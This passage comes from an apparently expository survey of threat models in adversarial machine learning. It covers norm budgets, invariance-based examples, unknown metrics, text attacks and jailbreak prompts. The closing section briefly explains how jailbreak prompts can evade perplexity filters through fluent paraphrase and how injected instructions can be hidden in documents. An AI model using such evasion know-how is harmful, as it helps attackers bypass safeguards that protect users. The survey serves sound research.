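Any norm budget large enough to include these changes would also include images of other digits, so improving a defence within the usual budgets is unlikely to stop them.

Gilmer and colleagues also suggest checking what happens if the attacker submits unaltered images until the model makes a mistake. The CIFAR-10 network from Mądry and colleagues classifies 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, so this would take about eight tries on average. Against a network with 95% accuracy, it would take 20. By this test, a defence that lowers accuracy on unaltered images makes the system easier to attack.

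Goodfellow disagrees with his co-authors on this point in a separate passage of the same paper. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find and repeat them, and that researchers should estimate how often an attacker will be present. In one comparison, the benefit of a defence outweighed the loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

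The paper's criticism applies only to work that claims to improve security. Gilmer and colleagues accept that small perturbations can be worth studying for other reasons. They also don't reject norms altogether, and they praise earlier research on spam filters for giving a realistic reason for its L0 limit.

### The case for keeping norm budgets

Carlini and colleagues concede that norm budgets are a highly limited model of real threats. But they argue that a model which fails under small norm-bounded changes will "almost certainly" fail under more realistic attacks too, although passing the test doesn't make a model safe. A precise budget also makes it possible to refute a defence's claims.

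They give two reasons for studying robustness that don't depend on a realistic attacker. One is to find rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, but a deliberate search might find it. The other is to measure how far machines are from human abilities. Small changes suit this purpose because a change that people don't notice can't affect their answers.

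*Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) defends norm budgets as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical. It argues that methods developed for norms carry over to other kinds of change. For example, a small rotation of an image can be very large in every pixel norm, but a researcher can describe the rotation by its angle and set the budget on that instead.

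They also argue that nobody can define general similarity in meaning between images formally enough to certify it. A second neural network could measure the similarity, but an attacker might fool both the classifier and this second network at once. The attacks on LPIPS show that this worry is reasonable. Their argument is a good reason to use norms in proofs, but it doesn't show that robustness under a norm predicts much about real attacks.

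Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the common objection that norm budgets are both too weak, because real attackers aren't confined to small changes, and too strong, because they give the attacker complete control over the model's input, which many real attackers don't have.

### An attacker who can't set individual pixels

If an attacker has less control than the norm test assumes, a model can fail the test and still be safe from that attacker. Let $B$ be the set of inputs within the norm budget and $S$ the set that a real attacker can produce. An adversarial example in $B$ is certain to be a threat only if it is also in $S$. If a website doesn't compress uploaded images, an attacker can set every pixel, so $S$ contains $B$ and the claim by Carlini and colleagues holds. Someone who alters a road sign can't control the exact pixel values, which also depend on the camera, the distance and the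 light.

As an extreme example, suppose a linear model has 3,072 weights, half of them 0.01 and half −0.01, and the correct label leads by 0.5. An L-infinity attack of 8/255 can lower that lead by 0.96, which changes the answer. But an attacker who can only brighten or dim the whole scene moves every value by the same amount, assuming none reaches the limit of its range. The contributions then cancel, so the lead doesn't change.

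Most physical attackers fall between these two cases. Someone with stickers can't add faint noise to every pixel but can make large changes in a small area, so $B$ and $S$ overlap, but neither contains the other. For this attacker, the claim by Carlini and colleagues is a prediction about how networks behave, and it could be wrong for a particular model.

There is some evidence for the prediction. Carlini and Wagner cite earlier work in which adversarial examples still fooled a model after being photographed. Mangal and colleagues list patterned glasses and T-shirts that fooled face recognition, and patches that made a model mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign. But those patterns are large and visible, so they don't show that failure under a small budget predicts failure in the physical world. A better test would check many models for any that fail under a norm budget but withstand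 physical attacks.

Carlini and colleagues note that researchers often assume, without saying so, that the attacker controls the model's input features directly. This assumption is a problem for text too, because most perturbed embeddings don't match any word. If a language model fails on one of them, that doesn't prove that any typed sentence would make it fail in the same way.

### Changes that alter the right answer

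A norm budget can also be too large, so that it includes images whose correct label has changed. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, looked for such images. They wanted an altered image $x'$ that people label differently from the original $x$ although the model's answer stays the same:

$$F(x') = F(x), \qquad O(x') \neq O(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \leq \varepsilon$$

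Here $O$ is the label that people give. These are called invariance-based adversarial examples, because the model's prediction stays the same when $O$ changes. The usual kind changes the model's prediction while $O$ stays the same.

Their program altered an MNIST digit by searching the dataset for the closest digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts, and using it as a guide. For L0, the program grouped the differing pixels into clusters and copied only some clusters, to keep the change small. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

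Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. The table shows the share of altered digits for which at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

| Change | Made by | New label |
|---|---|---|
| L0 (successful changes averaged 26 pixels) | Program | 55% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Program | 21% |
| L-infinity, 0.3 | Hand | 26% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Program | 37% |
| L-infinity, 0.4 | Hand | 88% |

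The usual MNIST budget of 0.3 is therefore too large for at least a fifth of the digits. Goodfellow's table of digits had suggested a limit of 0.38, but it compared only digits already in the dataset, and an altered digit doesn't have to look like those. With a budget of 0.4, someone can fade a white stroke to 0.6 and brighten the black pixels of a new stroke to 0.4, which reduces the difference in brightness between them from 1 to 0.2.

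On the successful changes at 0.3, an undefended network agreed with people's new labels 33% of the time, while the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained at that budget never did. These percentages come from few images, but a second experiment gave a similar result. Tramèr and colleagues trained a series of networks with L-infinity budgets between 0 and 0.4, and networks trained with larger budgets agreed with people less often. Even those trained with budgets below 0.1 agreed less often than an undefended network.

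Certificates don't solve this problem. Zhang and colleagues had built an MNIST classifier with a proven accuracy of at least 87% under L-infinity changes of up to 0.4. On the 100 images the program altered at that budget, the classifier gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 images altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time.

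The proof correctly guaranteed that the classifier would keep its answer, but for these images the answer should have changed. Mangal and colleagues later stated in a theorem that certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack if the true label stays the same everywhere within the budget. That condition doesn't hold on MNIST with a budget of 0.4.

Tramèr and colleagues explain why such networks still score well on ordinary digits. MNIST digits are centred, upright and almost purely black and white, so rules that people would never use can work on them. For example, the number of pixels brighter than 0.5 helps identify an 8 in MNIST, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects that number. Also training on rotated and shifted digits made networks agree with people more often, but networks trained with large budgets still did worse than an undefended one.

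The evidence is weaker for photographs at the usual budgets. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 32/255, four times the usual budget, turned CIFAR-10 images into other classes. They also cite a change of 16/255 that made an ImageNet cat look like a shower curtain. RobustBench allows only 4/255 on ImageNet, although some attacks on vision-language models allow 16/255.

### Could a better metric remove the conflict?

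Tramèr and colleagues argue that the trade-off doesn't depend on using the wrong norm. They call a distance "aligned" with people's labels if every input is closer to all inputs with the same label than to any input with a different label. No Lp norm meets this condition for natural images.

If the distance is not aligned, some inputs are closer to an input with a different label than to one with the same label. In L2, for example, a handwritten 4 can be closer to a 9 than to a noisy copy of itself, as in Goodfellow's table of digits. No budget then guarantees the right label for both the 9 and the noisy 4. If the budget is large enough to include the noisy 4, the model must also label the 9 as a 4, and if it is smaller, the model may misclassify the noisy 4.

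They also prove that building an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself. Given such a distance, one labelled example per class would be enough to classify any input. A new image of a 7, for instance, would be closer to the labelled 7 than to any other labelled digit, so picking the nearest example would always give the right answer.

This result is strong, but it relies on a very demanding definition of an aligned distance, which must place every photograph of a dog closer to every other photograph of a dog than to any photograph of a cat. Even a perfect measure of visible difference wouldn't do that, because photographs of two dogs in different poses look far more different than a photograph of a dog and a copy with a cat's face edited onto it. A metric that only had to identify invisible changes could be much easier to build. A model that withstood all of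 those changes would avoid the conflict within that small budget, but it could still fail on a change that people notice and consider irrelevant.

### When the metric is unknown during training

A defender may not know which metric will describe the attacker. *Adversarial Examples and Metrics* (Döttling, Grosse and colleagues, 2020) constructs a task where this uncertainty badly hurts the defender. In a simplified version, each input contains three encryptions of its own label, 0 or 1, each under a different key. The keys are so long that a small model can store only one.

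The distance between two inputs adds up a weight for each part that differs:

$$\Delta_w(x, z) = \sum_{i=1}^{3} w_i \,[x_i \neq z_i]$$

Each of the three metrics gives a different part a weight of 1/3 and the other two parts a weight of 1. The attacker must stay below a distance of 1, so they can change only the part with a weight of 1/3.

If the designer knows the metric before training, the model can store the key to a protected part and always answer correctly. Otherwise, the attacker can find out which part the finished model reads and choose the metric that leaves that part unprotected. The attacker can then replace that part with an encryption of the opposite label, which makes the model answer wrongly every time. A larger model with all three keys could decrypt every part and take a majority vote, which is correct under all three metrics.

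The full theorem uses many more parts and lets the model learn from examples, and it relies on standard kinds of cryptographic assumption. In the paper's numerical example, a model of size $10^{10}$ is enough for a known metric, but no model smaller than $2.5 \times 10^{12}$ is robust if the attacker chooses the metric later. (The theorem's own formula gives $5 \times 10^{13}$ for those numbers, so one of the two figures is probably a slip. The gap is large either way.)

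In Tramèr and Boneh's proof, no classifier of any size could resist both L1 and L-infinity attacks. Here a large enough model resists every attack, and the difficulty is fitting the evidence into a small one. The theorem shows that such tasks exist, but photographs don't contain encrypted labels, so it doesn't show that image classification is one of them.

### Text that readers are allowed to find odd

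Many text researchers still require attacks to be imperceptible. *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls this necessary and explains that researchers enforce it with proxy measures because human checks are slow and expensive. The earlier surveys of readers suggest these proxies don't work very well.

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) question this requirement in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* They argue that most papers mix up several purposes, including security, testing models and producing extra training data, and so lose sight of what an attacker would want. They propose testing attacks on security tasks and starting from real attackers' goals. They also released Advbench, a collection of security datasets, and a simple attack based on hand-written rules, which they say has more practical value than earlier methods.

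*From Hero to Zéroe* (2020) makes a similar point about particular attackers. It argues that spammers and people posting on social media are unlikely to replace words with synonyms or paraphrase sentences, and it studies changes to spelling instead. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter can write "1d1ot". Readers will notice the digits and still understand the word. A politer synonym would be harder to notice, but it wouldn't convey the insult.

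Some attackers need to avoid suspicion. A fake product review has to look genuine, or customers will ignore it. But customers never see an earlier version of the review, so the number of changed words doesn't matter to them.

Recent attacks on text classifiers still mostly use the older measures. *Q-FAKER* (2025) takes its tasks from Advbench (disinformation, toxicity, spam and sensitive information) but scores its texts on sentence similarity, perplexity and added grammar errors. *RL-ATTACK* (2026), which attacks classifiers for textual entailment, reports sentence similarity, along with perturbation rates that are mostly around 5% or less. These measures make it easier to compare attacks, and similarity gives some indication of whether an attack has preserved the message, but a spammer has much less reason to care about grammar.

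### Prompts to language models

Requiring imperceptibility makes even less sense for most jailbreak prompts. The person who writes the prompt usually also sends it, so there is nobody to hide the changes from. The attack succeeds if the model gives the harmful answer, however strange the prompt looks.

The practical limits depend on the kind of attack. For the token-level attacks that Fu and Wang (2026) describe, researchers can limit how many tokens the attacker adds. Mangal and colleagues point out that some strings of gibberish don't fit into an Lp ball around the original input. Counting changes helps little with attacks that rewrite the whole prompt, such as the paraphrases used in *MixAT* (2025). The new prompt has to ask for the same thing as the original, and researchers may also want it to read fluently.

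Fluency can matter even if no person reads the prompt. A defender can reject text with unusually high perplexity, which would catch many meaningless suffixes but miss a well-written paraphrase. An attacker facing such a filter needs prompts with ordinary perplexity under the filter's language model. Human readers matter if the attacker hides instructions in a document or web page that someone else will open, but the text only has to look unremarkable to a person who has never seen the original.
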